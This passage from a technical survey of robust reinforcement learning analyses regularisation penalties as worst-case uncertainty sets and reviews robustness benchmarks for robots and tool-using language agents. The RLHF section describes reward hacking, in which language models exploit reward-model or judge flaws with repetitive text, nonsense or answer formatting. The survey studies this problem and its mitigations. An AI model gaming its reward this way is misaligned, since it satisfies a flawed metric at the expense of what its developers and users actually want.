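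Even a ball that meets both limits contains errors that don't sum to zero. In the earlier example, the next-state values are 10, 5 and 0, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With δ = 0.1, the penalty before discounting is 0.1 × √125, or 1.12. The worst "probabilities" are 0.41, 0.26 and 0.20, which add up to only 0.87, so the adversary in effect removes some of the probability. If every value were 100 higher, the missing probability would lower the expected value by much more and the penalty would be 18.2, although the agent's actual risk would be the same.

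*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) removes this problem by requiring the errors to sum to zero. For a Euclidean ball, the penalty then depends on how far the values are from their mean. In the example, the penalty falls to 0.71, and adding 100 to every value no longer changes it.

The corrected formula can still imply negative probabilities. If the nominal model always leads to the middle state, the formula gives a loss of 0.71, which would require a probability of −0.07 for the best state. The largest loss among valid distributions in the ball is 0.35. The same paper therefore also requires transitions with zero probability under the nominal model to keep zero probability. If the simulator is deterministic, the set then contains only the simulator itself, as a KL ball does.

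Allowing the ball to include vectors that are not valid probabilities makes the penalty too large. The computed value is still a lower bound on the policy's return under every valid model in the ball, as with a rectangular hull, provided the update has a fixed point.

### Speed and robustness in the R² experiments

The most obvious gain is speed. Derman and colleagues compared ordinary updates, updates with the penalty, and robust updates that each solve an optimisation problem.

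| Computation | Ordinary | With penalty | Robust, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a policy in a 5 × 5 maze | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding a policy in the maze | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98–119 s |
| One table update, 10 × 10 rover task | 0.001 ms | 0.008 ms | 30 ms |
| One network update, Cartpole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

In the maze, the penalty and the solver gave the same values, as the theorem predicts. The penalty is faster because it replaces a numerical solver with a formula, so the speed-up would be smaller compared with the specialised robust updates that exist for some norms.

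Derman and colleagues prove that their tabular method, R² Q-learning, converges to the optimal robust values if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. In the rover task, the agent tries to reach a goal without hitting rocks. When they made the rover's movements more random at test time, the R² and solver-based policies lost less reward than the ordinary policy.

For larger problems, they added the penalty to a DQN variant with two hidden layers of 256 units. The agent cannot compute ‖v‖ over all states, so it uses a random batch of remembered states and smooths the result over time. This proxy leaves out states the agent has not visited, and it depends on the batch. If the norm is the square root of a sum of squares, doubling the batch size raises it by about 41%, even though the uncertainty is unchanged.

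They trained five agents per method on Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountaincar, then changed physical parameters such as gravity. The R² agents did about as well as the solver-based ones, and both were usually more robust than ordinary agents. The exception was changes to Cartpole's pole mass, which all three handled about equally well. In Mountaincar, the R² agents coped best with changes in gravity.

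The theorem does not explain these gains. The agents used the same radii for every state and action, so the penalty was the same for every transition in a batch. In Cartpole, each step gives a reward of 1 until the pole falls, and in the other two tasks each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. A constant penalty only rescales these rewards and leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the penalty stays below 1 in Cartpole. In the rover task, it lowers the reward for every step, which favours shorter routes even though these pass closer to the rocks. The improvement may instead come from the penalty's effect on how the agents learn.

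### The KL penalty as a set of reward errors

Many algorithms penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀. In a single state, the usual penalty is (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀), where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over actions a drawn from π.

This penalty is also a worst case. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which an adversary lowers the reward for action a. The penalty equals the largest expected loss, Σ π(a)Δ(a), that the adversary can cause while satisfying

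Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

To prove this, write β Σ π(a)Δ(a) − KL(π‖π₀) as the average under π of log(π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a))/π(a)). By Jensen's inequality, that average is at most the logarithm of Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)), which the constraint keeps at or below zero. So no allowed adversary can cause a loss greater than the penalty. The choice Δ(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) satisfies the constraint and causes a loss equal to the penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) studies reward sets that correspond to penalties of this kind, and Derman and colleagues derive the same worst-case rewards differently.

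No term in the constraint can exceed 1, so an action can lose at most log(1/π₀(a))/β. With β = 10, this limit is about 0.46 for an action with π₀(a) = 0.01 and about 0.07 for an action that the reference policy takes half the time.

If the adversary lowers some rewards, it must raise others. For example, if it lowers the reward of the action with π₀ = 0.01 by 0.40, it must raise the reward of each remaining action by about 0.08. The average of Δ under π₀ can never be positive, because an agent that keeps the reference policy incurs no penalty and so has no protection against a fall in its average reward.

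Suppose a reward function contains an error outside this set. The reference policy takes one bad action 1% of the time and ordinary actions otherwise. Ordinary actions have a reward of 0, and the bad action has a true reward of −0.5 but a recorded reward of 0.5. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is proportional to π₀(a) exp(βr(a)), so at β = 10 it takes the bad action 60% of the time. The objective gives a lower bound of 0.09 on the return, but the true return is −0.30, compared with −0.005 for the reference policy.

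If the sum in the constraint equals K instead of 1, a bound still holds, but the guaranteed return is lower by (log K)/β. Here K is about 221, which lowers the guarantee from 0.09 to −0.45. Applying this correction requires knowing how large the reward errors are and how often the reference policy encounters them.

### KL penalties in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that score well under a reward model, a network fitted to human judgements. The reference policy is usually the language model before this stage. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. (RLHF papers usually write β for the penalty's coefficient, which is 1/β here.) The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the language model exploits flaws in the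 reward model and can produce repeated text or nonsense that still scores well.

If the whole response counts as the action, the result above covers this penalty directly. But the cap on each response's reward error is then very loose, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At β = 10, the set allows an error of up to 23 in its reward.

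The set allows much smaller errors when many responses share a flaw. If the reward model overrates all of them by the same amount, their total probability replaces π₀(a). For example, if one in 10,000 reference responses has the flaw, the set covers an overrating of at most 0.92, and only if the reward model underrates other responses enough to compensate. A shared overrating of 3 is therefore outside the set, even though the set would allow an error that large in almost any single response.

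The set's shape is partly sensible because it allows larger errors for responses that the reference model rarely writes, where reward models tend to be less reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking gets worse as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data. But probability is only a rough guide to the size of the error, since a reward model can score a rare response accurately or a common one wrongly. The guarantee also covers only rewards on the training prompts, not a change in what users ask.

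*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar objection. A KL limit restricts how far the policy can move, and so how much damage a faulty reward can do, but the policy still optimises the faulty reward. The paper recommends correcting the reward itself.

An experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports this view. It trained policies on an ordinary reward model and on a pessimistic one, each with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made the policy much better with the ordinary reward model but worse with the pessimistic one. If the reward model already allows for its own errors, adding the KL penalty guards against the same errors twice and rules out good policies far from the reference.

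Other ways of keeping the reward accurate may also work better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights have little effect on the objective. It derives a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy, and finds that smaller gradients go with more accurate rewards in practice. Gradient regularization beat a KL penalty in RLHF, as judged by a GPT model. In mathematics tasks, it also kept the policy from concentrating on the answer's format or exploiting a language model judge.

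Some recent training runs drop the KL penalty altogether. The paper on regret optimisation cites Hu and colleagues, who improved reasoning with PPO and rule-based rewards without a KL term. Because the penalty protects only against reward errors, leaving it out is reasonable if the rules measure success accurately. But the format problem in the gradient experiments arose with rule-based rewards, so these rewards can also have flaws worth guarding against.

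Even where developers keep the penalty, the training code may not apply it exactly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses training in which the code estimates the KL term from samples and clips it, which adds error. For example, if the code clips log(π/π₀) at c, the penalty on any response is at most c/β, even where the exact worst case is larger.

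### Maximum-entropy training

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the approach behind SAC, gives the agent a bonus for the entropy of its action choices. With n actions, the entropy is log n minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy. The bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant, and it protects against the corresponding reward errors.

Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a version of this for whole episodes. The adversary has one budget for the episode and can use more of it in the states the policy visits most.

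They also prove a result about uncertain dynamics, but it requires training on a different reward. To protect the return for a positive reward r over T steps, the agent must train on

(1/T) log r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state.

The maximum-entropy objective for this altered reward then gives a lower bound on the worst-case return for r. If p is the training model and p̃ the adversary's, the adversary's budget limits the sum, over the states the policy visits, of the logarithm of the integral of p/p̃ over all actions and next states. This sum becomes large if the adversary makes a likely transition rare. For discrete actions, the budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a larger entropy bonus protects against a larger set of adversarial models.

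Most users of SAC train on the ordinary reward, and Eysenbach and Levine state that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. If the next-state entropy is the same everywhere, training on a reward r̂ gives a robustness guarantee for the return under a reward proportional to exp(T·r̂). With T = 1,000 steps, a difference of 0.01 in r̂ becomes a factor of about 22,000 in that reward, so the guarantee has little bearing on the original task.

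They compared SAC with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. In a pushing task, SAC learned several routes to the goal and TD3 learned only one, so a new obstacle on that route stopped TD3 much more often. When they moved the puck mid-episode, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus handled the larger shifts. In a peg-insertion task, they moved the hole to the worst position they could find. Both methods succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small, but only SAC succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and both failed beyond that. In separate tests with changed body masses, SAC with a large entropy bonus did at least as well as the two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues.

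The theorem on dynamics covers few of these changes. An obstacle makes some transitions impossible, so p/p̃ becomes infinite and the change lies outside the set. The theorem also requires the next state to have finite entropy, which it does not have in a deterministic simulator with continuous states. A more direct explanation of the results is that the agent has learned several routes, which helps only if at least one of them still works after the change.

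Eysenbach and Levine also tested changed rewards in four standard control tasks. Only the maximum-entropy agents did well under the worst reward function in the theorem's set. But the return under that reward function is the maximum-entropy objective, so the test mainly confirms that the agents optimised their training objective. It does not show that they would tolerate the errors people make when writing reward functions.

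### Continuous control and penalties on parameters

Zhang and colleagues, whose method for uncertain physical parameters appeared earlier, argue that continuous control still lacks a link between robustness and penalties on the value function. The penalty for a Euclidean transition ball involves a sum of squared values over infinitely many states, and the penalty for an L1 ball involves the largest absolute value over all of them. Neither is practical to compute for a neural value function.

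Their penalty on parameters, the uncertainty set regulariser (USR), avoids this problem because the agent can estimate this penalty from sampled next states near the observed one.

The convergence proof requires the uncertainty set to be small. In one version, an adversary shifts the mean of a Gaussian around each next state. With 17 state variables and γ = 0.99, the proof allows a shift of at most about 0.25% of the Gaussian's standard deviation.

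Zhang and colleagues trained the agents in a nominal simulator, then changed one physical parameter at a time. They compared six versions of SAC: one without a penalty, two with ordinary penalties on the value network's weights, and three with USR. The "adaptive" version of USR is the one with the stretched uncertainty set. The table gives each version's average rank over four parameters, where 1 is the best.

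| Task | No penalty | L1 weights | L2 weights | L1 USR | L2 USR | Adaptive USR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 4.50 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Walker standing | 2.50 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Quadruped walking | 5.25 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

Adaptive USR ranked first in every task, but in Walker it only barely beat the agent with no penalty. The weight penalties made the Walker agents less robust, although Zhou and colleagues had reported that a similar penalty made walking robots more robust.

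The ranks come from the average return over a range of parameter values, so they don't measure the worst case. A policy could rank first and still fail completely at one end of the range.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot in simulation and ran each policy 50 times on the real robot. The agent with adaptive USR could stand, while the one without a penalty could not. In the walking task, the agent without a penalty hardly moved its legs. The USR agent moved all four and reached a higher speed, but it still performed worse than it had in the simulator.

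## How deep robust methods perform in tests

Zhang and colleagues rank methods by their average return over a range of parameter values. To estimate worst-case performance, researchers instead run the trained policy under many simulator settings and look for the lowest score.

### Estimating a worst case with a grid

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the uncertain parameters, such as friction and torso mass, and a range for each.
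2. Pick evenly spaced values in each range and list every combination.
3. Run the trained policy for several episodes in each combination and average its returns.
4. Take the lowest of these averages.
5. Repeat everything, including the training, with several random seeds, and average the results.

If step 3 measured each expected return exactly, step 4 would give an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return, because the grid contains only some of the models in the uncertainty set. The return may be lower at a model between grid points. Suppose a walking robot gets a return of 900 at a friction of 0.4 and 850 at 0.5, but only 300 at 0.45, where its foot starts to slip. A grid with steps of 0.1 would miss the dip and give a worst-case return of 850. Ruling out such dips requires a limit on how fast the return can change with friction. That limit is hard to establish for a legged robot,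 because a tiny change can decide whether it falls.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect, making the estimate of worst-case return too low. Suppose the expected return is 1,000 at each of 1,000 grid points, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 200. Averages of five episodes then have a standard deviation of about 89, and the lowest of the 1,000 averages will typically be near 710. Re-estimating the return at the apparent worst point using only fresh episodes removes this bias.

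Averaging over seeds measures how well a training method usually does, but a deployed robot uses a single policy, whose worst-case performance may be far below that average.

The number of combinations in a grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values for each of three parameters, five episodes per combination and 1,000 steps per episode, testing one policy takes 5 million steps. With 13 parameters, it takes 5 × 10¹⁶ steps. A grid also keeps the parameters fixed during each episode, so it tests the policy only against a static adversary.

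Testing settings drawn at random needs fewer runs when there are many parameters. If a policy succeeds in all 1,000 random settings, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 0.3% of such draws, however many parameters vary. This limits how common failures are, but not how bad the worst one is.

### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*), a benchmark built around such grids. They compared five methods on five MuJoCo tasks, each with three uncertain physical parameters. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, these are ground friction and the masses of the torso and back thigh.

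The baseline is TD3 trained in the nominal simulator. Domain randomisation draws random parameters for each training episode and maximises the average return. The other three methods train against an adversary, which chooses physical parameters in M2TD3, applies forces in RARL and alters the agent's actions in NR-MDP. All five use TD3 and train for five million steps with each of ten seeds.

The table scales scores so that TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1 for each task. The ± figures are standard deviations over the ten seeds. The first six rows are worst-case scores, and the last row is the average over the grid.

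| Task | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1 ± 0.27 | 0.44 ± 0.30 | −0.25 ± 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 1 ± 0.16 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | −0.10 ± 0.24 |
| Hopper | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 1 ± 0.65 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | −0.31 ± 0.40 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 1 ± 3.32 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | −2.22 ± 1.51 |
| Walker | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 1 ± 0.63 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
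| All tasks, worst case | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1 ± 1.01 | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |
| All tasks, average case | 1.68 ± 0.72 | 1 ± 0.59 | −0.30 ± 0.71 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 has the best overall worst-case score, but much of its lead could be due to chance. In the original units, its worst-case return on Ant is 2,323, against 20 for domain randomisation, a gap of nearly ten standard errors with ten seeds each. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors on Walker and less than one on each of the other three tasks.

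The scaling also amplifies noise. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 beats TD3 by about 7,300 points, with a standard error of about 9,300, and every score for the task is expressed as a multiple of this gap. NR-MDP's score of −2.22 on this task accounts for most of its overall average of −0.58, which would be about −0.18 without the task.

In the worst-case scores reported by Zouitine and colleagues, domain randomisation did better than RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and RARL did better on Ant and HumanoidStandup. They write the opposite in their text, that domain randomisation outperforms RARL except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

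RARL had a better worst-case score than ordinary TD3 but a lower average-case score. According to Zouitine and colleagues, this shows that a robust algorithm can produce policies of little practical use. However, RARL learned slowly on Walker and stabilised only near the end of training, so longer training might improve its scores.

NR-MDP had a lower worst-case return than TD3 on all five tasks, although its policies coped well with the adversary they had trained against. On HalfCheetah, its return was 10,990 against that adversary and −819 at the worst point of the grid. Learning to resist altered actions evidently did not prepare the agent for different friction and mass. RARL also trained on a different kind of disturbance from the one tested, while M2TD3 and domain randomisation varied the physical parameters during training.

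### Large observations, small uncertainty sets

The observations in these five tasks have between 11 and 376 dimensions, but the uncertainty sets have only three. On HumanoidStandup, the policy network takes 376 inputs and has about 167,000 weights, while the adversary chooses three body masses. M2TD3's search for the worst masses may fail, but it is far easier than searching for the worst next-state distribution separately in each state.

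These sets are also highly structured and not rectangular, because each uncertain parameter, like the robot's payload discussed earlier, affects many states at once. M2TD3's results therefore show that training a large policy network against a small, structured set can help, but they provide little evidence about sets with hundreds of uncertain quantities.

The suite lets users change up to 13 parameters in Ant and HumanoidStandup. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each would take 8,192 combinations. That is feasible, but it would miss any worst case that lies between those extremes.

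Low-dimensional sets can still contain models far from the nominal one. Ant's front left leg has a nominal mass of 0.04, but its test range runs from 0.01 to 3.0, up to 75 times the nominal value. Hopper's nominal torso mass, 3.53, lies outside its test range of 0.1 to 3.0. The TD3 agents thus faced bodies very different from those they had trained on, which makes TD3 a weak baseline for this test.

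The comparison also leaves out the methods closest to the theory, which train only in the nominal simulator and approximate the robust Bellman operator. Zouitine and colleagues say these methods have a stronger mathematical basis but perform worse, because they cannot learn from other models in the set. They add that the theoretical work generally does not lead directly to algorithms for complex benchmarks.

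### The dispute over domain randomisation

Domain randomisation needs no adversary and few changes to the training code. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) attributes much of the method's practical success to this simplicity and to its efficient use of graphics processors, which can run many different simulators in parallel. However, the method largely lacks the guarantees of robust control. Fujinami and colleagues developed a version with stability guarantees, but only for the linear-quadratic problem.

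In the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, domain randomisation had the best average-case score on every task. On Ant, its average return over the grid was 7,501, compared with 5,577 for M2TD3, but its worst-case return was almost zero. A uniform average gives little weight to a small region of bad settings. For example, if a policy fails only when all three parameters are in the top fifth of their ranges, that region is 0.8% of the settings, so even complete failure there lowers the average by less than 1%.

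Random sampling also finds such regions less often as the number of parameters grows. With three parameters, about 40 of 5,000 training episodes would have all of them in the top fifth. With 13 parameters, the chance that even one of the 5,000 episodes would is about four in a million. An adversary that follows gradients might find the region much sooner, provided the return declines steadily towards it.

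The choice of range matters just as much. In the study that introduced RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries, Vinitsky and colleagues found that domain randomisation failed on HalfCheetah when its range was poorly chosen. In the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, domain randomisation achieved its best worst-case score on the same task, higher even than M2TD3's, but it had trained on the same ranges that the grid tested. Outside a benchmark, the designer has to guess the range. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is also unusually tolerant of variation, because the robot stays well balanced when its mass or the friction changes.

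*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested policies on changed dynamics without further training. The policies had been trained either without randomisation or at one of four increasing levels of it. Narrow randomisation often did better than none, but widening it could reduce the gains. The best width depended on both the task and the algorithm. SAC, for example, benefited substantially in the walking and standing tasks, while all three algorithms did well with narrow randomisation in a finger-spinning task.

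A wide randomisation range makes the learning problem harder and may make the policy more cautious (*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that a robot trained to be safe under very different dynamics may move conservatively even when its real dynamics are close to nominal. It recommends measuring the important parameters first, randomising what remains uncertain, and testing at settings the agent did not see in training.

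This kind of caution is a common complaint about worst-case methods. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes domain randomisation, too, as often producing inefficient or conservative policies. The strong average results in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite show that this doesn't always happen, even with wide ranges.

Varying a simulator's parameters over a modest range during training can greatly increase a policy's average reward under varied conditions, while only slightly reducing its reward in training. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum. One trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the fixed-parameter policy earned an average reward of 440 ± 176 and the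 randomised one 643 ± 232. During training, the randomised policy earned slightly less, 398 compared with 428. The test results are averages over the kind of variation the randomised policy had trained on, and the wide spread means that some of its episodes went much worse than the average.

Safety constraints are a stricter test than average reward. Queeney and colleagues compared their optimal-transport method, which shifts each observed next state in a harmful direction, with other approaches, including domain randomisation. Domain randomisation met the safety constraints in only 76% of test cases, even though it trained in an adjustable simulator, which the optimal-transport method does not need.

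### Tests with more kinds of disturbance

*Robust Gymnasium*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, covers over sixty tasks, including some with robot arms, dexterous hands and humanoids. Its experiments use only a few of these tasks, and no single test covers all the robust methods. It reports the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

| Methods | Disturbance | Result |
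|---|---|---|
| PPO and SAC | Random noise in HalfCheetah's observations or actions | Returns fell quickly as noise grew, especially if it was absent in training |
| OMPO | Changing gravity and wind for Ant, changing body lengths for Hopper | Returns fell significantly |
| RSC, ATLA and DBC | Linked changes in a door's position and handle height, or an object's position and colour | RSC held up best |
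| CRPO and PCRPO | Noise in Walker2d's actions or cost signal | CRPO degraded quickly, PCRPO much less |

RSC was built for the third kind of disturbance. It alters the training data so that the agent doesn't rely on accidental correlations, such as one between an object's colour and its position. ATLA instead trains the agent against an adversary that falsifies observations, so its weaker result shows how it performs under a disturbance it wasn't designed for.

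PCRPO earned more reward with disturbances than without them, which suggests that some noise in training can help. In another experiment, false observations chosen by a language model lowered the return of a PPO agent controlling Ant more than uniform random noise did.

*Robust Gymnasium* does not compare domain randomisation with RARL or M2TD3, and it tests no algorithm based on the robust Bellman equation. It usually measures performance in the deployment environment, without searching for the worst model in a set.

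*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic comparison. Its main experiment tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On its scale, 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of a good reference policy. With the mildest changes, the robust algorithms averaged 10.3 points more than the standard ones. With the most severe changes, both groups scored lower and the advantage fell to 5.1 points.

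Part of that advantage comes from the underlying algorithms, so Chen and colleagues also compared robust methods with the same algorithms minus the robust component. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

| Kind of method | Gain in points | 95% interval | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the training simulator | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Online, changes the learning rule or observations | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
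| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |

The first group, which contains domain randomisation and RARL, gains about as much as the second, given the width of the intervals. The second group's gain may be partly due to longer training. ATLA and a variant with a penalty on changes in the policy trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, the algorithm they build on.

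The library includes one algorithm that comes directly from the theory, the robust fitted Q-iteration of Panaganti and colleagues. It has no matching standard algorithm, so it is missing from the table above. Chen and colleagues grouped it with two other offline methods that change the learning rule. The group's average was 2.9 points above that of all the standard algorithms, the smallest gain of the five groups. The methods that generate possible futures gained 9.8 points. The group average doesn't measure how well robust fitted Q-iteration did on its own, but it is no evidence that the theory-based update is ahead.

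In a separate experiment on Hopper, Chen and colleagues tried many disturbances of each kind. SAC with domain randomisation did best among the online methods when the dynamics changed or the robot received its commands late. Its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% from their normal values, but the tests included motors at 80% strength and sudden pushes, so domain randomisation can help outside its training range. Some of this lead may come from SAC itself, since methods that reuse old data, as SAC does, generally scored higher on the walking and running tasks. ATLA with the added penalty was best when observations or actions contained errors.

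These scores are averages over the tested conditions, so they do not estimate the worst case. The main experiment also changes only one factor at a time, so it would miss harmful combinations. Testing ten values for each of 13 parameters this way would take 130 tests, compared with 10¹³ for a full grid.

Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods from their comparison under several simultaneous changes, modelled on the variations that earlier robotics projects had used in training. For Hopper, the changes involved friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, motor noise and delays. Both methods fell below half of their nominal score, and the combination lowered scores more than any single change did. Delays alone reduced Hopper's score by about two-thirds.

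### Robots, images and language agents

Chen and colleagues also tested five PPO-based methods on two larger simulated robots: a Franka arm that opens a drawer, and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 123 observation variables and 37 action variables. On the drawer task, domain randomisation and a method called SPiDR both scored 99.6% for performance. But SPiDR kept the arm's joints within a cost limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did.

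SPiDR also trains on randomised simulators, and it treats an action as more dangerous when the simulators predict different next states. It does better than the domain-randomised agent, but it is trained with the joint limit as a constraint and the domain-randomised agent is not. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement comes from robustness and how much from the constraint.

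On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the episodes in which commands arrived late. Chen and colleagues found that only the two methods designed for safety, SPiDR and RAMU, combined good performance with good safety on both robots. RAMU, by Queeney and Benosman, is closer to the theory discussed earlier because it perturbs the predicted next states and uses a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. It was trained without domain randomisation, so its results are some evidence that a worst-case approach can help on a large task. Like SPiDR, though, it was given the cost limit.

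There is less evidence for agents that learn from images. The main experiment included a car-racing game with images of 96 by 96 pixels, but it changed the car and the road surface, not how the images looked. Algorithms that learn only from recent data, such as PPO, did better in this game than those that reuse old data. This result is better evidence about the underlying algorithm than about the robust component.

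Changes in appearance can reduce performance much more than changes in physics. Chen and colleagues trained a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and instructions, and tested it in simulation. At the largest changes they tried, it kept 95% of its nominal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the images were blurred. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested agents that plan with learned models of their environment. For most of these models, even mild visual changes sharply reduced the share of successful plans. Neither experiment compared a robust training method with a simpler one, so they don't show which approach handles these changes best.

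Researchers have also applied domain randomisation to language models that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compares versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that differ only in whether reinforcement learning used clean or perturbed tasks. Training on perturbed tasks recovered 11.9 percentage points, or about 26%, of the performance lost under changes to the reward. It also recovered 8.4 points, or about 27%, of the performance lost when tools returned temporary errors, although the training included no such errors.

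The paper attributes the second improvement to persistence. Among failed attempts with temporary errors, those missing a necessary call fell from about 380 to 240, while those with a wrong call rose slightly, from about 428 to 462. The model was therefore trying again more often, but not always correctly. Training on perturbed tasks made no difference when the model had to choose between tools with the same name.
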